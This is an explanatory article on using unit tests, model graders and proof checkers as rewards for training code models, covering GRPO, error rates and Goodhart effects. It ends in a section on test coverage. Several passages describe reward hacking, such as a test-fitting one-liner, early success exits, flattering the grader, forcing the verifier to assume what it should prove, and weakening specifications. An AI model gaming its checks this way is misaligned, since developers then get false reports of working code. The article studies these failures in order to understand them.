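# Unit tests, model graders and proof checkers as reward signals for training code models

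## The three reward signals and how a model learns from them

In reinforcement learning for code, a language model writes programs, separate software scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring programs more likely. This normally follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text and code that people have written. Learning to predict tokens doesn't ensure that a model's programs work, because two programs can share nearly every token and still differ in whether they work. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues), which describes an early system of this kind from Salesforce, cites studies that found very little correlation between a program's textual resemblance to a reference solution and its correctness. Developers try to address this problem with a score that depends on more than resemblance.

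In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The *reward* is a number given to each output, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. Le and colleagues treat each token the model emits as an action and base the reward on the finished program's test results.

The reward is a number that can come from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs; from a model grader, which is another model that reads the code; or from a proof checker, which accepts a program only with a valid proof that it meets a formal specification. Nobody can directly measure whether a program does the intended job on every input, so all three signals are proxies for that. They fail in different ways, and the consequences depend on how the optimiser uses the reward.

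### One training step

Much current work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a variant of it. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an average attempt would do. GRPO drops that network and takes the average from the attempts themselves. The trainer gives the policy one task, samples a group of $G$ programs, scores each one, and computes an *advantage* for program $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

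$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Every token of program $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, from its value at sampling. A penalty also grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy, though some later systems omit it.

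If two of eight programs pass and earn 1 while the other six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing program then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one program passed, its advantage would be larger, at +2.65, and the seven failures would get −0.38 each. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 wouldn't change these advantages, because the formula subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

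It follows that a group with equal scores has no effect. If all eight programs fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the optimiser has nothing to raise or lower. The same happens if all eight pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a tidier version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. Let $\bar{s}_{+}$ be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the passing programs more likely, and $\bar{s}_{-}$ the same for the failing ones. When $k$ of $G$ programs pass, the update for that task is exactly

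$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It peaks at an even split and vanishes when the group is unanimous.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task that the policy solves one time in twenty, eight attempts agree about 66% of the time. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such wasted groups at 44% for $G = 8$. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards them and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding this step raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50, but it was the last of several changes added in sequence,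 so the gain does not cleanly isolate the filter's effect.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces another variant, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation and a division by the length of the answer. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the multiplier changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma^2$. A task with one success in eight then moves the policy 44% as strongly as an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight relative to evenly split ones. None of the variants changes where the rewards come from, so if the scorer gives a wrong program the same number as a right one, all of them treat the two alike.

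### Unit tests

A *unit test* is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. The part that decides whether the result is right, usually an assertion, is the *test oracle*. In the benchmarks that Le and colleagues used, each test is an input with its expected output. The trainer turns the results into a reward, for instance 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or the fraction of tests that pass.

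One small task can serve to compare the signals. A function must return the first position of `x` in a list, counting from 0, or the list's length if `x` is absent. Suppose the policy writes this in Python:

```python
def find(a, x):
    # return the position of the first match
    pos = len(a)
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] == x:
            pos = i
    return pos
```

The loop does not stop at a match, so a later match overwrites an earlier one and the function returns the last position. Here are three tests that a reasonable person might write, and below them one that the suite lacks:

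| List | `x` | Expected | `find` returns | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | 5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| [] | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| [2] | 7 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| [5, 5] | 5 | 0 | 1 | no |

All three tests pass, so the program earns the full reward even though it is wrong. This error is called a *false positive*. The opposite error, a *false negative*, occurs when a correct program is denied the reward. That would happen here if whoever wrote the third test had mistakenly expected −1 for an absent value, which is what Python's `find` method for strings returns.

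Software engineers have two usual ways to judge a suite without knowing the bugs in advance. One is *coverage*, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the suite executes. The three tests above execute every statement of `find` and take its `if` both ways, so they have complete statement, branch and condition coverage. Coverage shows that a line ran, but not whether some other input would have made it misbehave.

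The *mutation score* is a stricter measure. A tool inserts small faults into a program, one at a time, and the score is the share of them that the suite detects. For example, a correct version of `find` returns `i` at the first match and `len(a)` after the loop. Suppose the tool makes four faulty copies: one swaps `==` for `!=`, one returns `i + 1`, one returns 0 for an absent value, and one starts the loop at position 1. The suite detects all but the last, for a score of 75%. Adding the test ([5], 5 → 0) catches that one too and raises the score to 100%. But the program that returns the last matching position still passes, because the new test's list contains only one 5. A fifth faulty copy that ran the loop backwards would have revealed this gap, so the score depends on which faults the tool inserts.

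### Model graders

A *model grader* reads the task description and the program as text and returns a number or a verdict. It does not have to run the program, so its score does not depend on a particular list of inputs, but the score is only an estimate of correctness.

Some graders are trained *reward models*. Developers train a network on examples, typically pairs of answers to the same question with the better one labelled, so that it gives the better answer a higher score. These scores have no natural zero, but that hardly matters when the training method subtracts the group's mean, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that the two fit together well. The labels can also come from sources other than people. Le and colleagues trained a "critic" on unit test outcomes to predict from a program's text whether it would pass, and used it to score individual tokens as well as finished programs.

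Other graders are *prompted judges*, which are ordinary language models instructed to assess the code. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, uses one after a proof checker. Bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy a specification of sorting, so a program can pass the checker without implementing the required algorithm. The judge reads each accepted program to check that it does. A developer can also give a judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria to score one by one. For the first-position task, a rubric might award one point for returning the length when `x` is absent and two for returning the earliest of several matches. The rubric directs the judge to the right question, but the judge still answers it by reading the code.

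A model grader might or might not catch the bug in `find`. If it traces the loop on a list with two matches, it will see that the second match overwrites the first. But the program also has a comment saying that it returns the first match, and a grader that relies heavily on comments may mark the program correct. In ordinary code, accurate comments probably do accompany working code, since careful programmers tend to write both. The comment is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a feature that accompanies correct code in the data without making it correct, and that a signal or policy comes to rely on. Deleting the comment doesn't change any output of `find`, so a score that changes when the comment is deleted is measuring something other than correctness.

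### Proof checkers

Tests sample a program's behaviour, whereas formal verification requires a checker to establish that a property holds for every execution the formal model allows (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). A *proof checker* therefore needs more than code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the checker's input into the *specification*, which states what the program must guarantee; the *implementation*, which is the executable code; and the *proof annotations*, which are the intermediate facts the checker needs to connect the two.

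The first-position task looks like this in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The example adapts one that Ma and colleagues give.

```dafny
method FirstPosition(list: array<int>, x: int) returns (pos: int)
  // specification
  ensures 0 <= pos <= list.Length
  ensures pos < list.Length ==> list[pos] == x
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> list[k] != x
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < list.Length
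    // proof annotations
    invariant 0 <= pos <= list.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> list[k] != x
  {
    if list[pos] == x { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which are conditions the result must meet. The first keeps the answer between 0 and the list's length. The second requires that an answer less than the length be the position of an `x`, and the third requires that no element before that position equal `x`. Together they allow only one answer for each list. If `x` is absent, the second condition rules out every position, so only the length remains. If `x` is present, the third rules out any answer after the first occurrence, and the second rules out any answer before it.

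The two `invariant` lines are annotations. A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier cannot step through it and uses only facts that hold at the start of each pass. It has to prove that the invariants are true on entry, that each pass preserves them, and that the postconditions follow from them when the method returns. The second invariant is trivially true on entry because there are no earlier elements when `pos` is 0. Each of these conditions is a *proof obligation*, as are the requirements that `list[pos]` stay within bounds and that the loop end.

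To prove the obligations, Dafny translates the code and specification into an intermediate language called Boogie and computes the *weakest precondition*, the least that must be true beforehand for the program to finish in a state that satisfies its postconditions. As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes, the system then turns the result into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver, typically Z3. If the solver finds that the formula's negation cannot be satisfied, no counterexample exists and the program is verified.

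If the last-position loop replaces the correct one, the first two postconditions can still be proved with suitable invariants. The third is false, because on [5, 5] the loop returns 1 while element 0 is a 5. No sound annotation can prove it, so the verifier rejects the code. If the specification omitted that clause, the faulty program would pass.

The verifier also rejects some correct programs. Without its invariants, `FirstPosition` behaves exactly as before, but the verifier can no longer prove the postconditions. Zhao and colleagues note that their benchmark counts such submissions as failures, and that a solver may also run forever or return "unknown", since the general problem is undecidable. These are false negatives if the reward is meant to measure whether the code is correct. They make unanimous groups likely when a model can program but cannot yet write proofs. But a verifier also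 reports which obligations failed, and Ma and colleagues use that report to give partial credit for the weighted fraction of obligations that a program discharges.

*Program verifiers* such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) call an automatic solver. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are instead *proof assistants*. In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof is a term of that type. The author usually writes *tactics*, which are commands that transform the open goals until none remain. Lean builds the proof term from these tactics, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, counts a tool as a proof assistant if it produces proof objects that a small kernel can check, a requirement known as the de Bruijn criterion. It therefore puts Dafny in a separate category. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019)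 reports that HOL Light's kernel has only several hundred lines of code.

The difference matters for a reward because it determines which software has to be free of bugs. A bug in one of Lean's tactics cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished term. With Dafny, as Zhao and colleagues point out, one also has to trust the solver, Z3, which is a very large program with a known history of bugs. However, the solver fills in much of the routine reasoning that the model often has to write out in Lean. Neither design protects against a specification that states the wrong requirements.

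### What changes under optimisation

*Goodharting*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the loss of agreement between a measure and the goal it stands for when someone optimises the measure. Training can cause this because it optimises the policy for the reward signal. For example, before training, the grader that relies on comments may give scores that track correctness quite well. Once the policy gains advantage from comments, it writes more of them whether or not the code works, and the score keeps rising while its connection with correctness weakens.

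*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended task. The three tests for `find` permit a very short example:

```python
def find(a, x):
    return min(len(a), 1)
```

This returns 1, 0 and 1 as the tests require, without using `x`. The equivalent with a proof checker is to insert a statement that makes the verifier assume what it should have proved. The last-position program has an ordinary bug that the small test suite doesn't catch, while the one-liner is a hack. Both get the same reward, so the optimiser reinforces them equally. Telling them apart requires reading the code, and the distinction can be hard to make in longer programs.

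Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three return the first position, three return the last, and two crash. Six pass the tests, and the faulty programs among them get the same advantage, +0.58, as the correct ones. Now suppose the same attempts are written in Dafny and only one of the three correct programs has adequate invariants. The verifier accepts only that program, which gets +2.65. The two correct programs without a proof get −0.38, the same as the programs that crash.

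The reward cannot reveal its own errors, so researchers need a second measurement. They usually use *held-out tests*, which they hide from the model, leave out of the reward, and use only to measure whether the code is right. For this task, both the last-position program and the one-liner would fail the single held-out case ([5, 5], 5 → 0).

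## What theory says about errors in a reward

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes a right program for some task. The scorer has a false-positive rate $\alpha$, the probability that a wrong program gets the reward, and a false-negative rate $\beta$, the probability that a right program doesn't. If the reward is 1 or 0, right programs contribute $p(1-\beta)$ to its average and wrong ones contribute $(1-p)\alpha$, so the expected reward is

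$$E[r] = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed, the expected reward is linear in $p$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\alpha$ and leaves the slope, $J = 1-\alpha-\beta$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is the chance that a right program earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does.

### Errors that strike at random

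If the error rates are the same for every program and $J$ is positive, a policy can raise its expected reward only by raising $p$. This holds even when most of the reward goes to wrong programs. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that solves the task 10% of the time, an average of 9 right programs and 18 wrong ones earn the reward in 100 attempts, so two thirds of the programs that the optimiser reinforces are wrong. But each right program has a 90% chance of earning the reward and each wrong one only 20%, so over many groups the policy becomes more likely to produce right programs.

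Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this implies for GRPO. They sort the possible outputs for a task into a few recurring types of solution and follow the probability of each type through training. The average advantage of right programs exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $J$ is zero, the share of wrong programs has no tendency to rise or fall, and if $J$ is negative, wrong programs come to dominate. If $J$ is positive, their share shrinks towards zero, so random errors change the speed of learning but not its outcome. At $J = 0.5$, by their estimate, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free reward.

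They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the unit test results as the truth and flipped them at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems, and after 1,410 steps the averages over five runs were:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
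| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ has the effect the theory predicts. The claim about where training ends up has weaker support, because the training budget was fixed and nobody knows whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%. The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also have different results, so $J$ doesn't capture the full effect of the errors, and false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. The claim also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty, the same equations give an equilibrium where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller $J$ leaves more wrong programs at that equilibrium, and longer training doesn't remove them.

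### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, the straight line can be inverted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections this way. The *backward correction* replaces each observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. A correct program passes 80% of the time, so its reward averages exactly 1, while an incorrect program's reward averages exactly 0. The drawback is that as the denominator $J$ approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large, whether positive or negative, and overestimating the error rates makes this worse.

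The *forward correction* needs only $\beta$. It multiplies the update for each passing program by $\beta$ and for each failing one by $\beta - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier then averages 0 for right programs and −0.7 for wrong ones. Right programs still become more likely, because probabilities sum to 1 and pushing the wrong programs down pushes the right ones up. GRPO's normalisation would undo any rescaling of a pass-or-fail reward, just as it removes the difference between scoring failures 0 and −1. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrections later, where the optimiser uses the advantages.

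The main experiments are on mathematics, with four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks. When rewards were flipped at random at the rates above, models trained with either correction performed nearly as well as models trained on clean rewards. In a more realistic test, a rule-based checker compared final answers, and a small language model called TinyV rechecked a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate $\beta$. The forward correction then beat the plain rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average, depending on the model.

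The derivation assumes that the rates are the same for every task and every answer, that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, and that $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Cai and colleagues deliberately broke the first assumption by keeping $\alpha$ at 0.2 and setting $\beta$ at 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The constant-rate theory doesn't predict this drop, because $J$ was positive for every format. Training with the forward correction reached 31.9%. So the corrections tolerate some departure from their assumptions, at least for refusals that depend on format. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

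### Errors that a policy can seek out

A fixed $\alpha$ is hard to defend for a real scorer. The rate is an average over the wrong programs that the policy currently writes, and training changes which ones it writes. If all three quantities can move, a small change in expected reward is

$$dE[r] = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,dp + (1-p)\,d\alpha - p\,d\beta$$

The policy can increase its expected reward by solving more tasks, by writing wrong programs that the scorer accepts, or by avoiding the kinds of correct program that it rejects. The false-positive rate is weighted by $1-p$, where $p$ is the true success rate, so the second route adds the most reward on tasks that the policy rarely solves. At $p = 0.05$ and with few scoring errors, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate adds nearly as much reward as a one-point rise in $p$.

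A small example shows how this plays out. On some task, 10% of a policy's outputs are right and 2% are *exploits*, wrong programs that the scorer always accepts. Both earn 1, and the other 88% earn 0. Let the update be multiplicative:

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i\,e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta r_j}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $\eta$ sets the step size. If $e^\eta = 2$, each step doubles the weight of every rewarded output and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

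| Step | Right | Exploits | Other wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 8.7% | 47.8% | 15.4% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 15.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 95.9% |
| limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

Training increases the shares of right programs and exploits by the same factor, so their ratio stays at five to one and exploits end up as one sixth of all outputs. The pass rate rises to 100%, but real success stops at 83%. An audit before training would have found that the scorer accepted only 2.2% of wrong programs. By the end of training it accepts all of them, so $J$ is zero and the reward provides no further training signal.

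On a task that the model can't solve, the outputs start as 0% right programs, 2% exploits and 98% other wrong programs. Exploits make up more than half of the outputs by the sixth step and eventually all of them. False negatives also worsen the result on solvable tasks. If the scorer rejects half of the right programs at random, they earn 0.5 on average and grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per step, while exploits keep doubling. Exploits overtake right programs at the fifth step and eventually make up all of the outputs.

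The exact figure of one sixth depends on the update rule. Rad and colleagues derive the multiplicative rule for a policy that is penalized at each step for moving away from its previous version. In their analysis of plain GRPO, the output that starts with the highest probability eventually displaces all others with equal reward. In the example, a single right solution at 10% would displace a single exploit at 2%. But if the right programs were ten different solutions at 1% each, the exploit would presumably displace them. Neither outcome is possible if the policy never samples the exploit. At 2%, the exploit appears at least once in about 15% of groups of eight.

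Experiments with planted errors help show when this happens. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known, and added one kind of error at a time. Random flips delayed learning, in line with the theory. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also only delayed learning, because one model learned to answer in Chinese. False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero as the model began writing Python-like code and making up its output.

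The collapse came from the behaviour that accompanied the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from an error-free scorer. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded away, which is closer to winner-take-all than to a constant ratio. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. Halving the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it erred only on one side of the correct answer, lowered that rate but made the outcome worse.

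All of these errors were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out as random flips do. In Zhang's runs, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short Python tasks, the share of false positives didn't grow over 400 steps, although repeatable errors would be expected to produce selection as in the table above. This may be because the errors had no common trick that the policy could reuse across tasks. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and each was an ordinary mistake that was rewarded on one task. No general theory predicts which errors will be selected. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of such a theory for exploitable errors under group-relative training the largest gap in the field.

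### What a finite set of tests can miss

For unit tests, part of the false-positive rate follows from simple probability. Suppose a program is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the tester draws $n$ inputs at random, independently of the program. Each test misses the fault with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the program passes them all with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a program fails on one input in a thousand, the chance that 100 randomly chosen tests all miss the fault is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. Catching it 95% of the time takes about 3,000 tests. Passing 100 tests rules out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 3% of inputs.

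The last-position version of `find` fails only when the list contains `x` at least twice. With `x` and a list of five numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, that happens about once in 100,000 cases, so 100 random tests would almost certainly miss the fault. A tester who thinks of duplicates can catch it with one test. Because good testers choose inputs deliberately like this, the formula applies to the faults that nobody thought of.

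Training also breaks the assumption of independence, because it reinforces whatever passes. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests. But if the policy writes 1,000 such programs, each with a different fault, about six will pass and be rewarded. The one-line `find` is the extreme case, because its form depends on the tests and it is certain to pass. Drawing fresh tests for each attempt would stop programs from being fitted to the tests in this way, though rare faults would still get through.

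A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so its coverage does not depend on $n$, and it rules out even rare violations of the specification. If the specification is right and the checker is sound, $\alpha$ is zero and $J = 1-\beta$, so the direction of learning is correct unless the checker rejects every correct program the policy writes. Learning may still be slow, since $\beta$ may be close to 1 for a model that can't yet write proofs.

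Much depends on those two conditions, though. As Ma and colleagues point out, a verifier checks a program only against the specification it is given, so a policy that can edit the specification can make it easier to satisfy. It can weaken a postcondition or strengthen a *precondition*, a condition that the inputs must meet. Adding the precondition that no two elements of the list are equal makes the last-position program provably correct, because the first match is then also the last. More tests shrink the gap that random testing leaves, but rechecking the same proof does not fix a gap in the specification. A soundness bug in the checker could be worse, because one trick might then work on every task.

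### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In a 2018 taxonomy, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can make it diverge from the intended goal. These mechanisms need different remedies, and unit tests, model graders and proof checkers differ in how exposed they are to each.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so that selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. A model grader's score is quality plus some error, so the top-scoring program out of many is likely to be one that the grader overrates. Unit tests show the same effect when a program with a rare fault happens to pass.

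The harm from errors in a reward depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error. If both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a program's expected quality is half its score, with both measured from their averages, so raising the score still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and among the top scores, higher ones go with lower quality. This analysis applies to scores without a ceiling, such as those of a trained reward model, and not to pass-or-fail rewards, which have no extreme values.

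In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves the policy outside the range where the measure was correlated with the goal. A reward model trained on ordinary programs may give a sensible score to a function with three comments and a meaningless one to a function with three hundred. Proof checkers have this problem when the specification is incomplete. For example, a specification of sorting might require only that the output be in order. Every sorting program that a person would write also keeps the elements of the input, so nobody notices that the specification doesn't require it. A policy searching for the shortest proof can then write a program that always returns an empty list, which satisfies the specification.

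*Causal* Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of policies trained hard against a reward model, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy writes longer answers that are no better. The comments in `find` are the equivalent for code. A proof checker's reward can have the same weakness if it is based on the number of obligations a program discharges. Well-verified programs have many loop invariants, but adding an invariant that states only `true` raises the count without proving anything. Ma and colleagues avoid this by fixing the list of obligations before the attempt begins. I see no natural case for unit tests with a pass-or-fail reward, since that reward depends on behaviour rather than on a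 feature that accompanies it.

The last kind, *adversarial* Goodhart, is deliberate gaming of the measure, and all three signals are vulnerable to it. A program can exit the tests early with a success code, include a remark that flatters the model grader, or tell the proof checker to assume what it should prove. The 2022 study of reward models excluded adversarial Goodhart because its models were too weak to game the measure this way, and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

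### When a proxy cannot be hacked

One might hope to find a reward that is imperfect but still safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when that is possible. Write $V_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $V_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

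$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable, and the set of all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions. For these policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so adjusting the probabilities can trade a little of one outcome for a lot of another.

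Two code-writing policies can easily rank in opposite order under the true and proxy rewards. Suppose one policy writes correct programs half the time and ordinary failures otherwise, so its true and proxy rewards are both 0.5. Another writes 30% correct programs, 60% exploits and 10% ordinary failures, which gives it a true reward of 0.3 but a proxy reward of 0.9. Such a reversal is possible if the scorer accepts even one wrong program or, less obviously, if it rejects even one correct program. For example, a policy that always writes correct code without a proof has a true reward of 1 but gets 0 from a proof checker, while a policy that writes verified code half the time and nonsense otherwise gets 0.5 on both. By this definition, even a sound checker with a perfect specification is hackable.

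The theorem still holds when the set of policies is restricted to those that score well on the proxy. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, where some unhackable pair of rewards always exists beyond the trivial ones. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally valuable. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, because no plan that scores higher on those two is worse overall. Rewarding it for only one room is unsafe, because cleaning that room alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two, even though it is worth less. But a language model that samples its outputs can vary their probabilities continuously, so this exception is of little help to developers.

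Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if a harmful move exists anywhere, even one that an optimiser may never make. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising it is reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below the base policy's. The policy that went from 10% correct programs to 83%, with exploits making up the rest, would not count as reward hacking, because its true reward rose. Nor would the policy that answered an unsolvable task with exploits, because its true success rate started at zero and could not fall.

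## Does test coverage predict the bugs a suite finds?

A unit-test reward accepts a wrong program whenever the suite misses the bug. Developers usually judge a suite by its coverage, because coverage is easy to measure and most programming languages have a tool for it. Software engineers have long disputed whether coverage predicts the bugs a suite finds, and most of the evidence comes from studies that did not involve training models.

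### Four steps from a fault to a failing test

A test reveals a fault only if four things happen. The test must reach the faulty code. Running that code must put the program into a wrong state, for instance by storing a wrong value in a variable. The wrong state must affect something the test can observe, such as a return value. Finally, the test must check that output strictly enough to reject the wrong value. Some testing textbooks call these steps reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

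The last-position version of `find` lacks a `return` after the line `pos = i`, so its loop runs on after the first match. Suppose the same code base has a function `contains(a, x)`, which returns whether `find(a, x) < len(a)`. Here is how far five tests get:

| Test | Runs `pos = i` | `pos` goes wrong | Output is wrong | Test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find([2], 7) == 1` | no | no | no | no |
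| `find([3, 5], 5) == 1` | yes | no | no | no |
| `contains([5, 5], 5) == True` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `a[find(a, 5)] == 5`, with `a = [5, 5]` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `find([5, 5], 5) == 0` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With [3, 5] there is no second match, so `pos` keeps the right value. In the `contains` test, `pos` ends up as 1 instead of 0, but both are less than 2, so `contains` correctly returns `True`. The fourth test gets a wrong position back but passes because it only checks that the element there is a 5. Only the last test exposes the fault.

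Coverage measures only the first step. Every test in the table except the first executes all the statements of `find`, so statement coverage can't distinguish the test that reveals the fault from the three that miss it. Branch coverage is lower for [5, 5], which reveals the fault, than for [3, 5], which misses it, because [3, 5] takes both branches of the `if` and [5, 5] never takes the false branch.

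A mutation score depends on all four steps, because a suite detects an artificial fault only when some test fails. But it measures those steps only for the faults the tool inserts, which may differ from the ones already in the program.

The missing `return` is a fault of omission. Such faults are hard to detect with coverage because absent code has no lines to execute. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. A function must average the integers from `n` to `m`, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if `n` is greater than `m`. A faulty version omits the −1 case. A test with `n` = 1 and `m` = 5 executes every statement in that version. A test with `n` = 7 and `m` = 5 exposes the fault but executes no new statements, so a tool that picks tests for coverage would treat it as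 redundant.

Tambon and colleagues propose measuring coverage of the task description instead. A language model judges whether a test follows from the description, and a requirement counts as covered if steering the model's attention towards it raises the model's confidence in that judgement. Tests generated to raise this measure revealed 49% of the faults on HumanEval and 57% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage. The measure will presumably be wrong where the language model misreads the description, but a gap of over 30 points on both benchmarks suggests that a large share of the faults code coverage misses in short generated functions are requirements the code leaves out.

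### Coverage and artificial faults

The four steps show that coverage isn't sufficient for finding faults. It could still be a good predictor if suites that reach more code also tend to check it better.

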